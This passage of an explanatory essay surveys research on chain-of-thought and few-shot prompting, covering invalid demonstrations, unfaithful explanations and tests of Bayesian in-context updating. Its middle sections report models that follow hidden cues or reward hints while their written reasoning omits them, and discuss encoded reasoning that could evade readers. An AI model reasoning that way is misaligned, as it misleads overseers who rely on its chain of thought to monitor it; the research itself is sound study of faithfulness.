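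| Task | Answers only | Ordinary chains | Placeholders | Unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 71.1% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 79.7% |
| Working out dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 80.0% |

A model can't learn arithmetic from α + λ = π, so the GSM8K demonstrations that used such equations must have helped in some other way. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh think the steps mainly show the model which symbols to reproduce in its output. They found that wording and patterns help only in combination, since removing either one from the GSM8K prompts eliminated the benefit.

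Their claim that the exact symbols are mostly immaterial is too strong. On the date task, using placeholders removed more than half of the benefit, and on the sports task, so did using invented athletes and activities. As Wang and colleagues point out, most of the altered demonstrations were still correct, because the questions had changed along with the reasoning, though there were exceptions, such as a demonstration in which the day after 30 April is 31 April. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether the details matter than of whether the logic does.

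### Why writing steps helps at all

If invalid steps in a prompt work nearly as well as valid ones, most of the benefit must come from the steps the model writes itself. The subtitle of *Why think step by step?* (2023) suggests why these steps help: "Reasoning emerges from the locality of experience".

Texts about a small town often mention its river, and texts about the river mention the sea it flows into. Hardly any text mentions the town and the sea together. If somebody asks which sea the town's rainwater ends up in, a model that answers at once has to use a connection it has almost never seen. If it writes down the river first, each step uses a familiar connection. In symbols,

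P(sea | town) = Σ P(river | town) × P(sea | river),

where the sum runs over rivers. (This assumes that the town tells us nothing more about the sea once we know the river.) A model that gets each connection right 90% of the time will then name the right sea at least 81% of the time, even if its immediate guess would be close to chance. Written steps also give a model more computation, since it does a fixed amount for each token.

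This would explain the ranking of the damaged prompts. A model that copies the jumbled order of the steps may mention the river only after the sea, when it is too late to help, while one that copies their irrelevance writes about some other river. Invalid logic in the demonstrations does little harm as long as the model writes sensible steps of its own.

Much of the benefit comes without any demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the step-by-step phrase alone raised text-davinci-002 from 12.5% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and hand-written demonstrations raised it to 46.9%. With Wang and colleagues' invalid demonstrations, the same model scored 39.5%. The two studies used different samples of questions and slightly different prompts, so small differences between their results may not mean much. But the invalid demonstrations seem to have helped about as much as the phrase, and valid reasoning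 added only another six to nine points.

### What the demonstrations tell the model

The natural conclusion is that the demonstrations mostly show the model that it should write a worked solution, with steps that are in order and relevant to the question. The model can already reason through such problems and only has to infer that it should. Wang and colleagues conclude roughly the same. This is another case of task recognition, except that the model recognises a way of answering instead of a set of labels.

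This leaves the nine points unexplained. The invalid demonstrations are in order and on topic, so they should have worked as well as the valid ones if order and relevance were the only signals. Perhaps the model learns a little from the logic. It may also have copied some of the bad steps, or the invalid text may be harder to process.

The claim that models infer the writer suggests another explanation. Somebody who reasons this badly is probably incompetent, so the model should expect a bad answer to the next question. The difficulty is that the loss then looks too small. The evidence about the writer is mixed, however. All the individual sums in the eight invalid demonstrations are right, and seven of the eight final answers are too. (The exception leaves a man with 37 golf balls when he should have 33.)

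Suppose a competent writer gets 95% of final answers right and an incompetent one gets 30%. Seven right answers and one wrong one then favour the competent writer by

(0.95/0.30)⁷ × (0.05/0.70) ≈ 228 to 1.

The quality of the logic can be treated as separate evidence about the writer. If each invalid chain is twice as likely to come from an incompetent writer as from a competent one, eight of them favour incompetence by 2⁸, or 256 to 1, which roughly cancels out the evidence from the right answers. If each is five times as likely, they favour incompetence by about 390,000 to 1, and the right answers hardly matter. A small loss therefore fits the account only if bad logic barely affects the model's estimate of the writer's competence.

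If so, better models should notice more of the errors and lose more points to them. With buggy code, the gap did grow with model size, but here the trend is reversed. Invalid reasoning cost text-davinci-002 nine points and the newer text-davinci-003 three, while Flan-PaLM lost none. More post-training might have made the last two models quicker to assume that the Assistant, a competent writer, was answering, but text-davinci-002 was also post-trained, and it kept about the same share of its improvement (73%) as PaLM, which wasn't (76%). Testing base models of several sizes from the same family would help to settle this. So far, the results fit much better with the view that models recognise a type of text than with the view that they infer an incompetent writer from bad logic.

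People can also learn from flawed examples. A pupil who sees the solution about the car might work out that the question wants a speed, that the distance stays the same and that 300 can't be right. Researchers would have to give models and people the same prompts to find out whether both use such examples in the same way.

A flawed example has a different effect when the prompt labels it as flawed. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. They made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in correct ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with only the correct explanations to 79.0%, and it also rose on the other six datasets. Simple copying would not predict this, since half of the explanations were now wrong. The gain fits the inference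 account, because the label "wrong explanation" changes what the model can infer from the text about the answer to come.

Chia and colleagues suggest that the model learns which mistakes to avoid, but their preliminary test gives some reason for doubt. They tried five kinds of wrong explanation, including irrelevant ones, and all five raised accuracy on GSM8K to between 76.0% and 80.2%. If the model were learning to avoid particular mistakes, the kind of mistake would probably matter more. Some of the improvement may come from the extra text in the prompt, or from the contrast making it clearer what an explanation should look like. A useful comparison would replace the wrong explanation with a second correct one.

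### Models that no longer need the examples

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 families, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The stronger models usually did no better with demonstrations than with a plain instruction to reason step by step, and sometimes did worse. Improving how the demonstrations were chosen or changing their number made little difference.

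The demonstrations initially seemed to help on GSM8K because of a fault in the scoring. The usual software takes the last number in the output as the answer, but the prompt told the models to put their answer in a box, and without demonstrations the software often failed to extract it. The demonstrations led the models to finish in a form that the software could process. They improved the score even when Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and reasoning with "xxx" and left only the closing phrase about the answer. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the software.

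Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did improve with demonstrations even under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models still needed the examples because they had seen less written reasoning in training. This agrees with the trend from text-davinci-002 to Flan-PaLM.

They also tried to improve the demonstrations by having stronger models write them, including DeepSeek-R1, which produces very long chains of thought. These demonstrations did somewhat better than the traditional ones and occasionally beat the instruction alone. Damaging the demonstrations had little effect in most cases. Replacing half of the words with "XXX" did no harm for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 72 billion weights.

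Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of the demonstrations. Part of their evidence is that the models' attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, were low for the demonstrations.

"Ignore" may be too strong a word. LLaMA3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but many of the questions it got wrong were different. It failed on 91 questions both times, on 92 only without demonstrations and on 91 only with them, so the demonstrations changed whether it was right on 183 of 1,319 questions. Almost any change to a prompt might do the same, so this shows that the examples affected what the model wrote, but not that it was using their reasoning.

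Every prompt in these experiments also included the instruction to reason step by step. If demonstrations mainly signal that a worked solution should follow, the instruction already gave that signal, which would explain why the examples added little. The literal reading explains this equally well, since a model that follows the instruction needs no examples either. Removing the instruction and checking whether valid, invalid and scrambled demonstrations still differ in their effects could distinguish the two explanations. A base model would be a better subject for this test, because the models in these experiments were all post-trained, and many post-trained models write out their reasoning without being asked.

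## Explanations that omit what the model took from the examples

Even when the reasoning in the demonstrations is valid, a few-shot prompt can suggest the answer to the new question without stating it. Here is a made-up example:

```
Which of these is a mammal?
(A) whale   (B) trout
Whales breathe air and nurse their young. The answer is (A).

Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?
(A) mercury   (B) iron
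Iron melts at about 1,500 °C. The answer is (A).

Which of these planets is larger?
(A) Mars   (B) Saturn
```

The reasoning is sound and both answers are right. The writer has also put the right option first each time, without mentioning it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, an early Anthropic assistant, prompts in which the answer to every example was (A). On new questions, the models often chose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, this reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Turpin and colleagues tested three kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion of the answer, so the (A) pattern alone may have reduced accuracy by less.

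Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) give an example of such reasoning in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote. They asked GPT-3.5 about the effects of an oil spill. With a neutral prompt, it wrote that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available, which supported option A. With a prompt biased towards option B, it wrote that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance. Each argument is plausible by itself, so a reader would notice the bias only by comparing them.

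The researchers also put a black square next to every correct option in the demonstrations. When they put the square next to a wrong option in the new question, GPT-3.5 chose that option 52 percentage points more often than without the squares. They then read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed one of their cues. For most kinds of cue, no response mentioned it. GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue most often, 4% of the time, when the prompt contained a suggested answer or an argument for a wrong one.

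### The pattern as a latent variable

"The answer is always (A)" is a property of the whole prompt, and a predictor can infer it the same way it infers that the writer is careless. Suppose a prompt has eight demonstrations with four options each, the answer is (A) every time, and the prior probability of the pattern is one in a thousand. If the right option's position were random, the probability of eight (A)s would be 1/4⁸, or 1 in 65,536. The demonstrations therefore raise the odds for the pattern from 1:999 to about 66:1.

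The new question is also evidence about whether the pattern holds. Suppose that, judging by the question's content alone, (A) has a 10% chance of being right. The pattern requires (A) to be right, while random placement would make it right 25% of the time, so the question multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. The odds still favor the pattern by 26 to 1, and the probability of (A) is about 0.97. If the content gives (A) only a 0.1% chance, that probability falls to 0.21. An ideal predictor should therefore follow the pattern on questions it is unsure about and mostly resist it on questions it knows well.

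The shift in the answer also affects the steps that come before it. In symbols,

P(steps | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt) × P(steps | answer, prompt),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With 0.97 on (A), the likeliest steps are those that people write on the way to (A). They don't mention the pattern because the demonstrations don't mention it either. Those argue from facts about whales and metals, and a sentence like "it has been (A) every time" would be out of place among them. On this account, the omission is part of predicting the text well, and the model needs no tendency to conceal anything.

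The formula assumes that the model has largely settled on an answer before it writes the steps. Researchers could check this with the method Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped small Qwen3 models at each step of a solution, generated 50 continuations from that point, and counted how many reached the original final answer. On ordinary maths problems, the models were committed to a wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of wrong responses without thinking mode and 12.4% with it. If the latent-variable explanation is right, these figures should be much higher when the demonstrations have the (A) pattern.

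### A learned habit of justifying answers

Post-training is a rival explanation. Human raters and reward models (models that score responses during training) judge an answer without access to the model's reason for choosing it. A tidy argument probably scores better than an admission that the earlier answers were all (A), so a model could learn to produce a plausible argument for whatever answer it gives.

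Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, looked for such a preference. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses to the same question, one that mentioned a cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o preferred the response that left it out for all the models and cues they tested. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers use.

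This habit would explain why the model doesn't mention the pattern, but the answer's move to (A) still needs another explanation, such as inference or pattern copying.

Another result from Chua and colleagues suggests that a general tendency to follow cues also plays a part. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not a user had suggested an answer. The training included no black squares, yet the effect of the squares fell from 52 points to 21. Fine-tuning on the model's ordinary responses also reduced the effect, but only to 34. A Bayesian could reply that the model learned from the training to treat hints of any kind as unreliable.

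Changing the demonstrations would be a better way to tell the explanations apart. If the reasoning in the demonstrations included remarks such as "(A) again, as in the last one", a model that continues the text in the same style should start mentioning the pattern, while a habit fixed by post-training should change much less. Researchers could also give the original prompt to a base model. If it followed the pattern and left it out of its reasoning, the omission would not require training on human preferences.

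### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are post-trained models that write long chains of thought before answering. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning, so they should be less prone to tidy justifications. Chua and Evans compared three of them with ordinary post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They kept only the cases in which adding a cue changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested, and a judge model decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. The table shows how often it did.

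| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Black squares in the demonstrations | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. The gap between that and R1's 59% must come from later training, which supports the habit explanation. But it also fits the latent-variable account, since a long chain of thought is a different kind of text from a worked solution. People mention hints when they think aloud. In one response, the Gemini model wrote that its calculation supported (A) but that the examples suggested choosing the marked option.

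These rates are probably a little too low, because some of the switches that Chua and Evans counted may have happened by chance, leaving the model no influence to acknowledge. Models changed their answers 1–5% of the time without any cue, compared with roughly 10–30% with one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, these models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases. So rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee that the reasoning will mention what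 led to it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Model size had little effect on how often they acknowledged hints.

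DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The rate does depend on the standard, since two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. It also depends on which part of the output researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, the reasoning contained words from the hint but the final answer didn't.

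Young gave one hint by moving the wrong option to position (A). This changed the answer in only 186 of about 6,000 attempts (3%), a rate no higher than Chua and Evans saw without any cue. The models saw one question at a time, and a single question can't establish a pattern, so this was not a failed replication of Turpin and colleagues' result. Young's figures for acknowledgement come only from hints stated in words, so they may be too high for a pattern that a model has to infer.

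Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gap in a larger study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions along with information about the user's preferences, such as their politics. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference than when it was given a summary, and less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message.

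In a separate test, all 11 models checked identified the user's preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so they hadn't simply missed the clues. But some answers may have matched the preference by chance, because each preference had two sides and only 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model already took a firm position without the cue.

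### Thinking in plain sight

A theoretical argument also supports trusting a base model's written reasoning. A transformer does only a fixed number of computing steps per token, so a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to pass through the text it writes. The model learned to write reasoning from text that people wrote for other people, and nothing taught it to leave notes that only it could use. On any task too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, it would therefore have to write steps that a person could follow. People who make this argument usually don't apply it to models trained on human feedback, since such training could reward hiding information.

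Gwern objects that interpreting a prompt as a human would doesn't show how the model computes. The same objection would apply to the steps the model writes, since they become part of the prompt for every later token.

Defenders of the argument have asked for a clear case of a model using information that people can't use. The (A) pattern isn't one, since any pupil would spot it. But somebody who reads only the explanation can't tell that the model used the pattern.

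Part of this disagreement arises because people treat three separate claims as one: that the explanation is understandable, that it helps produce the answer, and that it covers everything that influenced the answer.

The experiments with cues give little reason to doubt that the text is understandable. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer. But Gwern expects training on human feedback to make the text less understandable. Raters want answers that are short and correct, so a model might learn to encode intermediate results in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues looked for such a code by replacing parts of a model's reasoning with paraphrases, which should have destroyed any code, but accuracy didn't appear to fall.

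Whether the text helps produce the answer depends on the problem and the step. In one solution that Du and colleagues examined, a sentence about rechecking the problem didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while a similar sentence that uncovered a sign error raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Steps that affected the answer were more common on harder problems, and other models did much worse than they could have when asked to identify these steps from the text. So a person can understand every step and still not know which ones the answer depended on.

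The results of Turpin, Chen and Young refute the claim that the text reports every influence on the answer, at least for the models tested. They also refute the weaker claim that it reports the important influences, because the cues it left out changed the answer. Barez and colleagues call such reporting completeness and treat it as one of four conditions for a faithful explanation. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought rely on the written reasoning to show how a model reached its answer or that a system is safe.

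Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

This supports Gwern's objection, but much of the plain-sight argument is unaffected. That argument concerns only base models doing tasks that need many steps in sequence. The models in these experiments all had post-training, and adding two small numbers or noticing that every answer is (A) takes few enough steps for a model to do it without writing anything down.

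## Coin flips: testing whether the updating is Bayesian

Coin flips let researchers calculate what an ideal predictor would answer. This wasn't possible in most of the experiments so far, because nobody knows what prior a language model has for reversed labels or careless arithmetic. If a prompt lists independent flips of one coin, the coin's bias is the only unknown, its posterior follows from a simple formula, and the order of the flips should make no difference.

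### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor treats flips as exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. The ideal predictor from the coin game does this. Its probability for heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). For example, it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

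This holds for every prior over the coin's bias. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as someone who updates a prior over a hidden bias by Bayes' rule. Researchers can therefore test for this kind of updating without knowing the prior.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to check. It means that the forecast a predictor expects to make after one more observation equals its present forecast. After three heads in four flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. If the next flip is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 4/7. The predictor expects heads two-thirds of the time, so the average is

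2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3.

If the average had come out at 0.70, the predictor would already have had a reason to raise its forecast to 0.70.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain why this matters. Suppose a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The invented results contain no new information about the drug. If the model's forecast drifts as it reads them, the company could stop or continue the trial based on invented evidence.

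### Three experiments on exchangeable data

Falck and colleagues turned this into a test by having models continue sequences. In the coin experiment, a prompt described independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and listed 20, 50 or 100 results as 0s and 1s. The model then generated more tosses, reading each one before it produced the next. The researchers collected 200 continuations for each setting and calculated three statistics:

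- the difference between the average of the first half of a continuation and the average of the second half, which should be zero apart from chance
- whether a generated toss is related to the next toss as strongly as to a later one, which it should be
- how much the share of 1s varies between continuations, which reflects the model's remaining uncertainty about the coin and should halve when the prompt contains four times as many tosses.

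They compared the results with those of a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

When the continuation was half as long as the list in the prompt, most models passed the first two checks, with GPT-4 the main exception. When it was twice as long, violations were more frequent. At ten times the length, which the researchers tried only with Llama and Mistral, the forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

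The other two experiments produced violations of the martingale property even in short continuations. One used numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a stated variance of 1. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, but GPT-3.5 generated numbers with a variance of 0.71 instead of 1. The other experiment used patient records for an invented disease, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the others had the disease. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian predictor.

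On the third statistic, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 about the coin fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate as the prompt got longer. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

### What the violations count against

The long continuations are the weakest part of the evidence. Falck and colleagues expected models to fail there because small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss, 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations will contain at least one. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. The short continuations mostly passed the tests on coins.

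The test also assumes that the model treats the data as exchangeable. The experimenter knows that they are and says so in the prompt, but ordinary training text contains many lists of 0s and 1s that aren't coin tosses, some with a pattern and others with a trend. A Bayesian who suspects that 1s are becoming more common should forecast more of them further ahead, and would fail the test without violating Bayes' rule. The artificial documents of Xie and colleagues aren't exchangeable either, since each hidden state depends on the one before.

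Falck and colleagues therefore refute a fairly specific claim, that models update exactly like a Bayesian who believes the prompt's description of the data. This is the claim that matters for the drug company. It matters less for the idea that a few-shot prompt is evidence about a kind of text, because that idea can hold even if the model doesn't believe the prompt.

If mistaken expectations about the data cause the violations, training on coin tosses should remove them. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses. The fine-tuned model came closer to passing the checks but still failed some, so the network's limits probably contribute too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only post-trained models in the study, generally did worst.

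### Random sequences and sudden shifts

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that models expect patterns. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and other OpenAI models to generate flips of a coin with a stated bias, and collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each bias. GPT-3.5 got the overall share of tails about right, but the share varied too little between sequences, and long runs were too rare. People make the same mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy, when they try to invent random sequences. When the stated bias was exactly 50%, most of the output alternated between heads and tails.

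A simple rule reproduces part of this behaviour. It sets the probability of tails to twice the stated probability minus the share of tails in the last five flips. For a fair coin with four tails in the last five flips, that gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The rule isn't exchangeable, since it makes alternating sequences more likely than sequences with the same flips grouped into long runs.

Bigelow and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 sequences that repeat a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. The model answered with high confidence that short sequences were random, but beyond a certain length it rapidly switched to high confidence that they were non-random. A later version of GPT-3.5 showed the same kind of switch when it continued the sequences. It first produced random-looking flips, and after enough repetitions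 it produced only the pattern.

They interpret the sudden shift as a sign that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. But averaging can also produce a fairly sudden shift. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of 1/2, while the repeating pattern gives each flip that fits it a probability of 1, so each fitting flip doubles the odds for the pattern. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, the posterior for the pattern is 11% after seven fitting flips, 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen. A plot of this posterior would also show a long flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch.

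The two explanations differ in how steep the rise can be. With averaging, going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes at least seven flips if each one only doubles them. A switch within one or two flips would be too fast for averaging, so it would be evidence for selection, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't favour selection.

### A memory of a few flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave small open models, both base and post-trained, prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". With no example flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how often the coin lands on heads made little difference, and it generally still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Post-trained models followed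 the stated percentage somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

Actual flips had more effect than the statement. Three flips brought forecasts noticeably closer to the true bias, but even after 100 the forecasts didn't fully match it. Within one family of models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights, size hardly mattered. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to bad priors rather than bad updating.

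In their closest look at the updating, the researchers used a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The standard Bayesian predictor weights all flips equally, so at the end it would give heads a probability of about 0.50. The models adapted faster. To describe this, the researchers multiplied the counts of past heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1 this is the standard predictor, and with a smaller γ older flips count for less. In some cases the fit was almost perfect. The total weight of a long list of flips is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective number of flips a model uses to make its prediction.

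| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips effectively remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, post-trained | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but a predictor with an effective memory of two flips out of 100 is hardly updating on the evidence. Post-training, which they say generally shortens this memory, does so in Llama and Gemma but lengthens it in Mistral.

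Fading memory can pass the martingale test, which helps to reconcile these results with those of Falck and colleagues. Take a predictor that halves its old counts before it adds each new flip. With counts of 4 for heads and 2 for tails, its forecast for heads is 2/3. Heads would change the counts to 3 and 1, for a forecast of 3/4, and tails would change them to 2 and 2, for a forecast of 1/2. The weighted average is

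2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

exactly as the martingale property requires.

The same predictor is far from exchangeable. If it starts with counts of 1 and 1, it gives heads a probability of 0.44 after heads, heads, tails and 0.81 after tails, heads, heads. The standard predictor gives 0.60 in both cases. So a model can pass the first two checks of Falck and colleagues even if it forgets nearly everything. Their third check is better at detecting forgetting, because a predictor with a short memory stays uncertain about the coin however many flips it sees. Forgetting would produce the slow fall in uncertainty they found in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but other faults could too.

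Averaging over orders hides much of the problem. Over the three possible orders of two heads and one tail, the halving predictor's average forecast is 0.65, close to 0.60. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) similarly claims that language models are Bayesian only on average over orderings of the prompt. But a user normally gives the model one order, and on language tasks, too, the order of the demonstrations has sometimes changed accuracy a great deal.

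### Updating with written reasoning

In all these tests the model answers at once. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale property to chains of thought. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned about questions from forecasting sites, opinions from a debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, at successive steps. The researchers then fitted the line

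change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

For a Bayesian, M should be zero, because the current belief shouldn't predict the direction of the next change. A positive M means that a model which leans towards an answer tends to lean further towards it as it reasons.

M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. An M of 0.103 means that a belief that starts 50 percentage points higher than another moves about five points further upwards per step. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

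A model-based judge is noisy, but random noise can't explain these results. If the judge happens to score the earlier belief too high, the measured change will be too low, which pushes M below zero. The models received no new evidence while they reasoned, however, so the scores reflect how a model draws conclusions from what it already has. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a real reasoner can gain from thinking longer, so a model whose first answers are too cautious would also get a positive M if its reasoning rightly made it more confident. But He and colleagues found that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that much of the added confidence was unjustified.

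Written reasoning can also greatly improve updating. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models in three ways. One test looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4 should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't, and would lose 0.10 either way. Another test had models play Twenty Questions about animals to check whether their beliefs stayed consistent between answers.

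In the third test, ProteinWorld, each game has its own invented classes of protein, with new names and random probabilities for the results of each experiment, so a model can't rely on memory. The researchers fix the prior, let the model choose experiments and update its beliefs, and compare these beliefs with the right answer, which is the exact posterior for the same results. In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, so the researchers approximate it by simulation.

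The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated the posterior exactly in the simpler version and remained consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right posterior in the harder version. Filbry and colleagues argue that scientific agents may no longer need separate software to update their beliefs.

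However, the models had the relevant probabilities and could calculate with them, as with the lists of numbers that Nguyen and colleagues used. The result is therefore weak evidence about inference within next-token prediction.

### Three claims called "Bayesian"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that a language model computes exact posteriors when it predicts the next token. The evidence rules this out for coins and similar data, at least for the models tested so far. An ideal predictor of independent flips wouldn't avoid long runs, discard all but a few flips, or change its forecast when the same flips are reordered.

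Most explanations of few-shot prompting depend on a weaker claim, that the model approximates a posterior under a prior nobody has written down. Forecasts move in the right direction as flips accumulate, and on short continuations most models behave much like the ideal predictor. The claim fits small transformers trained on suitable data much better than it fits general language models. A model that effectively uses only the last two flips can hardly be said to approximate a posterior, unless its prior is that the coin changes almost constantly. So the evidence doesn't rule the claim out in general, but the approximation can be very poor even on one of the simplest problems in statistics.

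The weakest claim is that Bayes' rule describes the model's behaviour well, whatever happens inside the model. Gupta and colleagues explicitly claim no more than this. Evidence counts against this claim only if it shows that another description predicts the behaviour better. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that a trained model can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes training itself a Bayesian update of the weights.

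### Whether a free choice of prior can fit anything

Critics can say that the approximate claim is safe from refutation only because its defenders choose the prior after seeing the model's behaviour. They are right if anything may count as a hypothesis, because any behaviour would then be consistent with Bayesian updating. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so a Bayesian whose only hypothesis is that the text comes from this model would agree with all of its predictions, including those that show the gambler's fallacy.

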